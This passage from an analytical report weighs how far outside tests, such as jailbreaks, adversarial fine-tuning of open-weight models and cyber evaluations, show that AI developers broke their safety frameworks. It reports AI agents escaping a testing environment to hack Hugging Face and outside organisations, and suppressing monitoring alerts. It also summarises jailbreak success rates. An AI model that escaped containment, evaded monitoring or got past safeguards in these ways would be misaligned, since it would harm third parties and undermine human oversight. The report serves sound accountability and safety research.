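The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give the date of the test. When the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. Other assumptions gave median gaps from 3.83 to 14.84 points, and among 746 papers that stated a date, the median was 3.52. They also counted "ChatGPT" without a version as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Choosing the likely version from the date instead reduced the overall median to about 9. The typical paper probably tested a model that was behind the best one available, but the gap may have been much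 smaller than the headline figure.

The audit is more convincing on how little the papers disclose. An AI model extracted the details from the full text of about 4,760 papers:

| Detail | Share of papers that state it, where it applies |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| When the test took place | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
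| Every relevant setting the audit checked | 1.2% |

These omissions can hide large effects. In Cisco's test, for example, turning on reasoning halved the success rate of long attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. Yet about half of the abstracts in the audit drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested.

The audit wasn't specific to safety tests, and it can't show that any particular paper's result would change with a newer model. But it is a good reason to distrust the common argument that a developer must be exaggerating a new model's abilities because a recent paper found that "AI" can't do the task. The paper may have tested a much weaker model, with reasoning turned off.

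### "That version is no longer available"

Developers often respond to an alarming result by saying that the tester used an old version, as Google did after the *New York Times* published its transcripts. This can be relevant to whether the danger still exists, but it doesn't address whether the developer's claim was true when it was made.

Suppose a developer calls its safeguards adequate on 1 March, a tester breaks them on 10 March, and the developer replaces the model on 1 April. When a newspaper reports the test in May, the developer can truthfully say that the model is no longer available. But people could use it for a month, and replacing it did not make the 1 March statement more accurate. To defend that statement, the developer would need to argue about the March model, for instance by showing that the answers the tester obtained were useless or that its monitoring would have caught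 a real attacker in time.

The reply is also weak evidence about current models unless someone repeats the test on them, because newer models are not always safer. FAR.AI repeated a test that asked models for persuasive writing on subjects including recruiting terrorists. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the extreme subjects, but that Google had got worse, with Gemini 3 Pro complying with nearly every request without a jailbreak. BioTIER's results for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 show that a model can also start refusing less often while keeping the same name.

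Critics can wrongly use an old test to dispute a claim about newer safeguards. If a developer replaces its safeguards in April and then calls the new ones adequate, an attack that worked in March doesn't contradict that claim. It does give outsiders a reason to try the same attack again, along with new ones.

Developers can usually rerun a tester's requests on a retired model, but outsiders often can't, so the tester's records may be the only independent evidence of how the model responded.

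### What a test report should record

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for papers. The shortest version requires a paper to state the exact model, whether reasoning was on, and whether the paper is about the best available AI or a particular tier. A companion document instead lists the model and the date as essential. Safeguard tests are hard to interpret without the date, because filters can change while the model stays the same.

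A report should let the developer identify what the tester used and, unlike GAO's redacted one, let outsiders repeat the test. At a minimum, testers should record:

- the exact version, using the identifier that the provider returns as well as the product name
- the date and time of each run
- the deployment surface, including which company's cloud service it was
- the settings, including reasoning mode, tools, token limits, any system prompt the tester wrote, and whether rerouting was on
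- the type of account, with any special permissions
- the number of attempts, including those that failed or that a filter stopped
- full logs of every request and answer, with stop codes and the name of the model that answered, kept privately if they are too dangerous to publish

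## What do outside tests show when anyone can download the model?

Testers of an open-weight model can be sure which version they have. They download the trained parameters as files, so two teams with the same files have the same model, and the developer can't change it between their tests. Outsiders can also train the model further, which is one of the best ways to reveal a hidden ability.

The same access makes refusals much less important, because users can remove them from their own copies. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), drawing on an analysis by Anthropic, puts the cost of doing so at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) therefore treats prompt-only tests as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model.

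Because a model's refusals alone can't support a claim that release is safe, the developer has to show that the model lacks the dangerous capability even after someone alters it, or that the model adds little to what people can already download.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

OpenAI made both arguments in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the larger model would stay below the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks, even if an attacker trained it further. The claim was unusually strong because it covered altered versions of the model as well as the released one.

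*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b. The researchers assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model until it refused almost nothing. They then trained one version further in biology and web searching, using data that included laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

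The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. At fixing errors in published protocols, it did worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. In hacking, it came within 3 points of o3 on professional-level puzzles but could not complete any of five simulated networks unaided.

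The conclusion depends on o3 being below the High threshold, but METR (2025), which reviewed the study, called o3 close to it. o3 had beaten OpenAI's expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but the protocol test. The outside reviewers recommended dropping that test from the criteria because it reflected real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it gave a unique safety signal, and added a new troubleshooting test, on which o3 also fell short of experts.

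Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a better-prepared attacker might get better results from the model. Their training data was fairly small and contained no previously unknown software flaws. They also used simple scaffolds, and cite *Incalmo* as evidence that better ones can help. More attempts would help too, and they estimate that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching open-source code in private, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

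### What could outsiders check?

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method rather than repeat the work, because the training was so expensive. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

METR made 17 of these recommendations. It could propose only changes that OpenAI could make in 14 working days, and it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. The transcripts it initially received came from o4-mini, another model trained in the same way, not from gpt-oss. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

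METR still objected that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that the altered gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they can't tell how close either model was to the level that would have changed OpenAI's decision.

SecureBio also tested the altered gpt-oss model. It did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's automated tests, although SecureBio found it less reliable overall. This supports OpenAI's comparison of the two models, but not the judgement that o3 was below High.

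Most later outside results are for the unaltered model. In a table published with its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, CAISI reports that gpt-oss scored 42.2% on a test of exploiting known web flaws and GPT-5 scored 65.6%. OpenAI had rated both models below High for cyber risk, so gpt-oss's lower score is consistent with its rating. The support is weak because CAISI did not train gpt-oss to hack.

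NBC News's finding that the gpt-oss models answered 97% of harmful requests doesn't contradict the determination either, because OpenAI had already assumed that attackers would remove the refusals. OpenAI's own study casts more doubt on how well another safety measure worked, the filtering of biological training data. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose data OpenAI had not filtered in the same way, so the filtering seems to have removed little ability.

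The best check would be for an outside team to repeat the training with better data and scaffolds. No one seems to have published such a test. If the retrained model scored well above o3, that would be strong evidence against OpenAI's claim, provided the team stayed within the budget OpenAI had assumed and used methods available at the time.

### DeepSeek's safeguards and DeepSeek's claims

In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request made directly, but that three simple attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every area tested, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work. The quickest was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek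 model, which worked without changes.

Struppek and colleagues don't give the number of requests, but a rate this high leaves little doubt that the refusals stop only people who make almost no effort. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI used DeepSeek's own programming interface, where DeepSeek could still block these attacks, but DeepSeek can't block them on copies that people have already downloaded.

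The result would contradict a claim that the model's safeguards were robust, but Struppek and colleagues cite no such claim by DeepSeek. It is good evidence that DeepSeek released a capable model with weak safeguards, and people can fairly criticise that whether or not the company claimed otherwise.

CAISI had found similar weaknesses in earlier DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that the most secure of three DeepSeek models answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying "American AI dominates", so the government welcomed the result. FAR.AI's test makes it less likely that political interest explains the finding, though that test covered a later model.

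According to CAISI (2026), DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then around two months old. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks it had chosen in advance and concluded that V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table shows some of the scores.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% |
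| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, questions not public) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, questions not public) | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek's model nearly matches Opus on well-known public tests but falls well behind on the two tests with unpublished questions. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, or on similar ones, and choose which scores to report. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on the hacking test from a sample of tasks. It also allowed only 1 million tokens, so the model might have done better with a higher limit. Even so, these results are better evidence against a claim by DeepSeek than FAR.AI's jailbreaks are.

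CAISI's lower estimate is only partly reassuring about safety, because OpenAI treated even GPT-5 as High for biological risk. CAISI did not test V4 Pro on biological weapons, so V4 Pro may be less capable than GPT-5 in that area. If it is equally capable, anyone can download a model that OpenAI would have released only with strong safeguards.

### Testing a model before the weights come out

Outside tests are most useful before a model's weights are released, while the developer can still change its plans. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

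Testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never took full control by running its own code, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In ten attempts to attack a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes cite no claim by Moonshot that the safeguards would, so again the weakness does not contradict any known statement by the company. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights.

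Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, published no safeguard or cyber results for GLM-5.2. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it scored far below even Opus 4.6. As with DeepSeek, the claim that outside tests contradicted was about capability, not safety.

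Z.ai was more open about the dangers of its next model, GLM-5.3. The company reported that the model scored higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and at first gave access only to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights to allow for safety testing.

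Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September. The model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had withheld Mythos Preview from the public, so it had reasons to stress the danger. But Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model it had tested and that it succeeded at least once in 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). These results agree with what Z.ai had reported about the model's ability.

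### Dangerous in itself, or only slightly worse than before?

People who agree on a model's scores can still disagree about whether its developer should release it. Some ask whether the model is dangerous by itself. Others ask about marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what attackers already have. The choice can change the verdict considerably:

| Model | Judged by itself | Judged against earlier open models |
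|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Below High, according to OpenAI | Adds little in biology |
| Kimi K3 | Far behind the best closed models at hacking | Clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 (32% against 24% on building exploits) |
| GLM-5.3 | Close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld | Solved 4% of a set of hard exploit tasks on which GLM-5.2 scored zero |

Kimi K3 looks fairly reassuring on its own but less so when compared with earlier open models. The reverse could easily happen, because a model over a danger threshold adds almost no risk if an equally capable one is already free to download. Withholding it would then prevent little harm, while researchers and businesses would lose a model they could run and adapt themselves.

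Marginal risk is hard to measure because the models used for comparison keep changing. When OpenAI began its study, it mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528. On SecureBio's tests, the altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the DeepSeek model with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out before OpenAI finished, and after including them, it concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance open models in biology. The same model might have looked worse if OpenAI had released it a few weeks earlier.

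OpenAI also compared its altered model with rivals that it had not trained further. Those rivals could probably have done better with further training, so the study may overstate how much gpt-oss added. Zhang (2026) warns more generally in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that such comparisons can mislead when people don't agree on a baseline.

Small increases can also add up to a large one. Suppose the best open model scores 25% on a test of dangerous knowledge, and developers accept any new model that scores no more than 4 points higher than the last. Five releases could raise the score to 45% without breaking the rule. A fixed limit of 40% would have ruled out the fourth. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

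Closed models are a poor baseline for judging open ones too, even when the closed models are more capable. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that hackers who use a closed model risk revealing their methods and targets to the company that runs it. An open model with the same score removes that risk, so it can help attackers more than its score suggests. Such a model may also arrive soon. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models at hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released in most of 2025.

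Commercial interests also affect this debate. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a public dispute between Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open one. Each company has a reason to prefer the comparison that suits its business. A developer's case for release is therefore more convincing if the developer sets the baseline and the largest acceptable increase before seeing the scores.

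## How strongly does a contradicting test show that a framework was not followed?

Most contradicting tests are weak evidence that a developer ignored its framework. They measure the released model, whereas adherence depends on what the developer did while preparing and selling it. Somebody can jailbreak a model even if its developer was careful, and a model that holds up may still come from a careless developer. A result is evidence of a breach only to the extent that it is more likely when the developer ignored its framework than when the developer followed it.

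### Starting from a 10% suspicion

Suppose someone thinks, before seeing any test, that there is a 10% chance a developer ignored its framework when it called a model's safeguards adequate. The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 developers ignored their frameworks, and testers find a narrow jailbreak that gets one developer's model to answer one forbidden question. Almost every model has a weakness like this, so assume the testers had a 99% chance of finding one if the developer ignored its framework and a 95% chance if it followed it. They would find one for 99 of the 100 developers that ignored their frameworks and for 855 of the 900 that followed them. The chance that this developer ignored its framework is therefore 99 in 954, or 10.4%, barely higher than the 10% estimate before the test.

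A universal jailbreak found within an hour is much stronger evidence that a developer ignored its framework. If the chance of finding one is 50% when the developer ignored its framework and 5% when it followed it, testers would find one for 50 of the 100 developers that ignored their frameworks and 45 of the 900 that followed theirs. The estimated chance that a developer with such a result ignored its framework rises to 50 in 95, or about 53%.

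In general, a result multiplies the odds of a breach by the ratio of the two likelihoods:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if ignored) / P(result if followed)

The ratio is about 1.04 for the narrow jailbreak and 10 for the universal one. Even 20 independent narrow jailbreaks would raise the estimate only to about 20%. If testers spent the hour without finding a universal jailbreak, the estimate would fall to about 5.5%.

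People can reasonably disagree about the inputs. If a careful developer's safeguards would fail within an hour 20% of the time, the universal jailbreak raises the estimate from 10% to only 22%. With the original likelihoods but a starting suspicion of 2%, the estimate rises to 17%. The right figure for a careful developer also changes over time. After AISI showed that one system could resist an expert for seven hours on biological misuse, it became harder to excuse a system that failed in ten minutes.

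### From a result to a breach

A result has to pass several steps before it is good evidence that a developer broke its framework:

1. **Right version.** The tester used the model and safeguards that the promise covered, and is reading the framework that was in force at the time.
2. **Within scope.** The framework covers this kind of harm at this level of severity.
3. **Reliable judgement.** Someone competent checked that the output was what the tester says it was.
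4. **Effort.** The attack took no more effort than the framework says the safeguards resist. For a claim about capability, the test took no more effort than the developer had promised to put into its own.
5. **Foreseeable.** The developer could have found the problem before release.
6. **No repair.** The developer learned of the problem and did not deal with it in the time it had promised.

A developer can break its framework before or after releasing a model. If nobody could have foreseen a weakness, releasing the model probably did not break the framework, but ignoring a later report of the weakness might.

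Whether a developer followed its framework can depend on which version applies, whatever tests of the model show. In August 2025 Stein-Perlman pointed out that Anthropic's standard for protecting its models from theft excluded many insiders, and that the company had added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard. A critic using the older text might have found a breach that didn't exist under the newer one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that unless companies log their changes and give reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened promise.

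Careless grading can produce false evidence that a developer did not follow its framework. Riegler and colleagues sent 225 automated attacks each to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o and had an AI judge score the answers. The judge counted 40% of the attacks on Claude as successful, but when one of the researchers read those answers, none contained usable harmful help. The judge had often mistaken a neatly structured refusal for compliance, so the 40% figure would have given almost no support to an accusation against Anthropic. For GPT-4o, the same check lowered the rate only from 60.9% to 45.8%. One person did all the checking and kept no record of individual decisions, though three automated graders using a published rubric also found that GPT-4o did much worse than Claude.

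The table shows how far the main findings get. "None set" means that the developer had promised no particular level of resistance.

| Finding | Right version | Within scope | Reliably judged | Within promised effort | Foreseeable | Left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND dialogues in which three 2024 models explained how to produce a virus | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Not applicable |
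| XBOW's agent, which broke into nearly twice as many targets with GPT-5 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Arguably | Yes | Not applicable |
| AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which took six hours | Not the final safeguards | Yes | Yes | None set | Yes | Unclear |
| FAR.AI's 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 from 1,000 random attacks | Yes | Unclear | Mostly | Yes, if xAI's 5% limit still applied | Yes | Unclear |
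| Amazon's rewording that got Claude Fable 5 to do security work | Yes | No | Disputed | None set for narrow jailbreaks | Probably | No |
| NBC News's single jailbreak that worked on four OpenAI models | Yes | Partly | Partly | None set | Probably | Apparently, for a time |
| GAO's attack plans from four chatbots | Not published | No | Mostly | None set | Yes | Unclear |
| The New York Times' transcripts about biological weapons | Partly | Partly | No | None set | Unclear | Unclear |

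None of the findings passes every step. Several do not get past the effort step because the developer never said how much effort its safeguards should withstand. The last step is nearly as hard to apply, since few promises come with a deadline. OpenAI, for example, commits to reviewing its safeguards when it gets good evidence against them, but sets no date for doing so.

FAR.AI's result for Grok 4.5 comes closest to showing a broken promise about safeguards, provided that xAI's limit still applied and covered the subjects where the jailbreaks worked. XBOW's result comes closest to showing one about capability testing. But OpenAI did not own XBOW's agent, so a developer that took its promise to use the best tools seriously might well have got the same lower scores.

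### What the published record leaves out

Testers who break a model usually publish, and those who fail often don't. This can make a published success much weaker evidence that the developer didn't follow its framework. Suppose 20 teams each spend an hour attacking a model whose developer did follow its framework, and each team has a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If the teams work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the developer had been careless, at least one success would be almost certain.

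A reader who sees only the successful team's article should therefore raise a 10% suspicion to about 15%, not 53%. If all 20 teams had published and 19 had found nothing, the results would be strong evidence in the developer's favour, because each team had a 50% chance of breaking a careless developer's model.

Commercial interests add to the bias in which tests get published. XBOW's test made the kind of agent it sells look good, and AISLE sells a system that doesn't depend on having the best model. Their results may still be correct, but a company has little reason to publish a test in which its own product added nothing. Developers can also be selective by publicising only the outside tests their models passed.

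Other pressures keep some successful attacks from being found or published. Testing safeguards usually means sending requests that the developer's usage policy forbids, so the company may close the tester's account halfway through. An academic who needs the same account for other research may decide not to risk losing it. Researchers at FAR.AI have said that confidentiality agreements keep some jailbreaks unpublished and that fear of punishment keeps other people from reporting theirs.

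Bug-bounty programmes can have a similar effect, because their contracts often restrict what participants may disclose. The developer then controls much of what the public learns. Anthropic reported that people in its programme had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours, but outsiders could not see how those hours were spent.

These biases push in opposite directions, but nobody knows how large either is, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Testers could reduce the first by registering the model, the number of attempts and the rule for success before they start, then publishing the result whatever it is. They would need developers' help to reduce the second.

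### Would legal protection help?

The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow set rules. To be useful, it has to protect testers from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits, because they can't finish a test without access. The rules would normally require testers to report serious weaknesses privately first, avoid accessing other people's data and not share hazardous answers.

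Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examines ten US state bills on advanced AI and finds that none has a safe harbour for security research done with AI. The bills regulate developers, but they could affect researchers indirectly. Michigan's bill, for example, requires large developers to treat a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk. Developers that have to plan for such attacks have a reason to block anyone whose work looks like an attack, including researchers using a model to check a system for flaws.

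That research differs somewhat from testing the AI model itself, though the two can overlap. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards by getting the model to do security work, and a monitoring system might not have distinguished them from attackers.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that a criminal can claim to be a researcher, and a developer that ignores suspicious requests from anyone who makes that claim weakens its own monitoring. Registering testers in advance would help, but a developer that keeps the register can turn away its harshest critics, so an independent body would be a better choice to keep it. A developer's promise of safe harbour also doesn't bind prosecutors or override laws on weapons information.

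The most useful safe harbour for judging whether a developer followed its framework would protect only tests that researchers register and report in full. The record would then include the tests that developers passed, and readers would learn how many attempts each jailbreak took.

### Do repeated failures discredit a developer's process?

Critics can argue that one jailbreak may be bad luck but a series of easy ones shows that the developer's process doesn't work. They are partly right. If testers found universal jailbreaks within an hour for two successive models, and the two results were independent, a 10% probability that the developer didn't follow its framework would rise to about 92%.

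Test results for two models from the same developer are seldom independent. The models might share a faulty classifier, or both might be vulnerable to a kind of attack that no company knows how to stop. A second failure with a different cause, or one that occurs after the developer was told about the first and did nothing, adds the most evidence that the developer did not follow its framework.

To show that a framework was not followed, the failures also have to be easy to produce. AISI found universal jailbreaks for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but this took experts hours, and OpenAI responded to each attack on GPT-5.6. The evidence against xAI is stronger. Cisco's attackers usually succeeded over several turns against one setting of Grok 4.1 Fast, and FAR.AI later found cheap universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. The two teams used different attacks and requests, so a quirk in one test would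 not easily explain both results.

The opposing view is that developers promise reasonable judgement in their frameworks, not perfect results, and that California's law makes a similar allowance for good faith. On this view, a jailbreak found after release shows only that the developer's judgement was wrong in some respect, which can happen even when the judgement was careful.

That is a fair description of the documents, but it can protect a developer from almost any evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that current frameworks may be better understood as tools for companies' own use than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. Stein-Perlman expected the plans for misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) to be so vague that companies could claim compliance even if they were being unsafe.

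OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High for cybersecurity. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the extra safeguards its framework required at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

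The Midas Project drew on test results as well as documents. It argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less capable model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI relied on its own substitute tests and staff judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

The benchmark scores give reason to question OpenAI's confidence, but they can't show whether it broke its framework, because that depends first on what the framework required. OpenAI published its clarification of the framework in the safety report released with the model, so outsiders couldn't question the new reading before the release. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode thought the original wording was clear.

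Repeated easy failures are good grounds for distrusting a developer's process, and customers and governments can act on that distrust without proving a breach. These failures don't show which promise the developer broke, if any. But a developer that defends itself by citing its reasonable judgement should be able to show how it reached that judgement, and the need to do so grows with each failure.

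### Has any regulator relied on an outside test?

No regulator or court appears to have found, based on an outside test, that a developer broke its safety framework. California's attorney general would have been the one to act on the Midas Project's allegation, but the office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

The same office sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the platform. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that its assurances about safe testing were misleading. These are close to allegations of non-adherence, but the state brought them under its unfair competition and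 public nuisance laws. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of the state's AI safety law.

Much of the evidence described in the suit came from OpenAI itself. The company told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also cited OpenAI's report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified.

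An outside test of ChatGPT would add little to the central allegations. The state accuses OpenAI of removing from experimental models the safeguards it puts on released ones, so evidence about a released model's refusals would not show how the experimental models were protected.

Other American suits are about the product that customers use. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The Florida Department of Legal Affairs had already accused the company of deceptive practices. Repeated outside tests could help show in cases like these that a harmful answer was not an isolated event. But the allegations concern consumer protection, so the states could win without showing that OpenAI broke a safety framework.

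European regulators may have more use for outside tests. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and has also opened a tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers. The requests cover external evaluation, security and how companies monitor the use of their models. Riegler and colleagues explain that the office can also evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability. A good outside test could prompt such an evaluation even if the test proved nothing on its own.

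The two European inquiries reported so far followed incidents, not outside tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such pre-release testing because it exempts research. That argument would be much weaker for models already on sale, which outsiders usually test.

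The clearest case of a government acting on an outside test is the US order against Claude Fable 5, which followed Amazon's finding. The order used export controls and was based on a fear of foreign misuse, so officials didn't need to show that Anthropic had broken its framework. The order's later withdrawal also didn't show that the company had followed the framework.

### Records that would settle a case

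A developer's own records can answer the question much more directly than its chatbot can. The most useful would be:

- logs of the developer's tests, with the date, model version, token budget and scaffold for each
- the pass marks, with proof that staff set them before they saw the scores
- the dated decision to release the model, with the names of those who approved it and any objections
- each outside report of a weakness, the date it arrived and what staff did about it

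Suppose an investigator finds that the log of a promised test is missing. If this happens with 90% of developers that ignored their frameworks, and with 1% of those that followed them, because they lost the file, a 10% suspicion that a developer ignored its framework rises to about 91%. That is a far larger change than even the quick universal jailbreak produced. Anthropic also admitted that it finished a round of evaluations three days late in 2024, based on dates that no outside test of Claude could have revealed. Records can also clear a developer, for example by showing that staff had found a jailbreak, measured how useful its answers were and had good reasons to accept the risk.

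Investigators may find that the records don't exist. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. Even a subpoena may not get investigators the evidence they need. The California Attorney General alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, which described some of the incidents only in general terms.

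Outside auditors could examine such records without waiting for a lawsuit. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

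This would be a big change for some of them. Seven of the twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored zero for involving even internal auditors. But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, well before anyone examined its test logs.

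How much an audit shows will depend on its terms. An auditor asked only whether a company has a safety process could approve one that staff routinely ignore. To judge adherence, the auditor would need to choose which releases to examine, see the original logs and compare them with the framework in force at the time. Outsiders would also need to know who could dismiss the auditor and whether the company could edit the findings. Even with good terms, an auditor hired in December 2026 can examine past decisions only through the records the company kept, so the disputes over models such as GPT-5 may never be settled.
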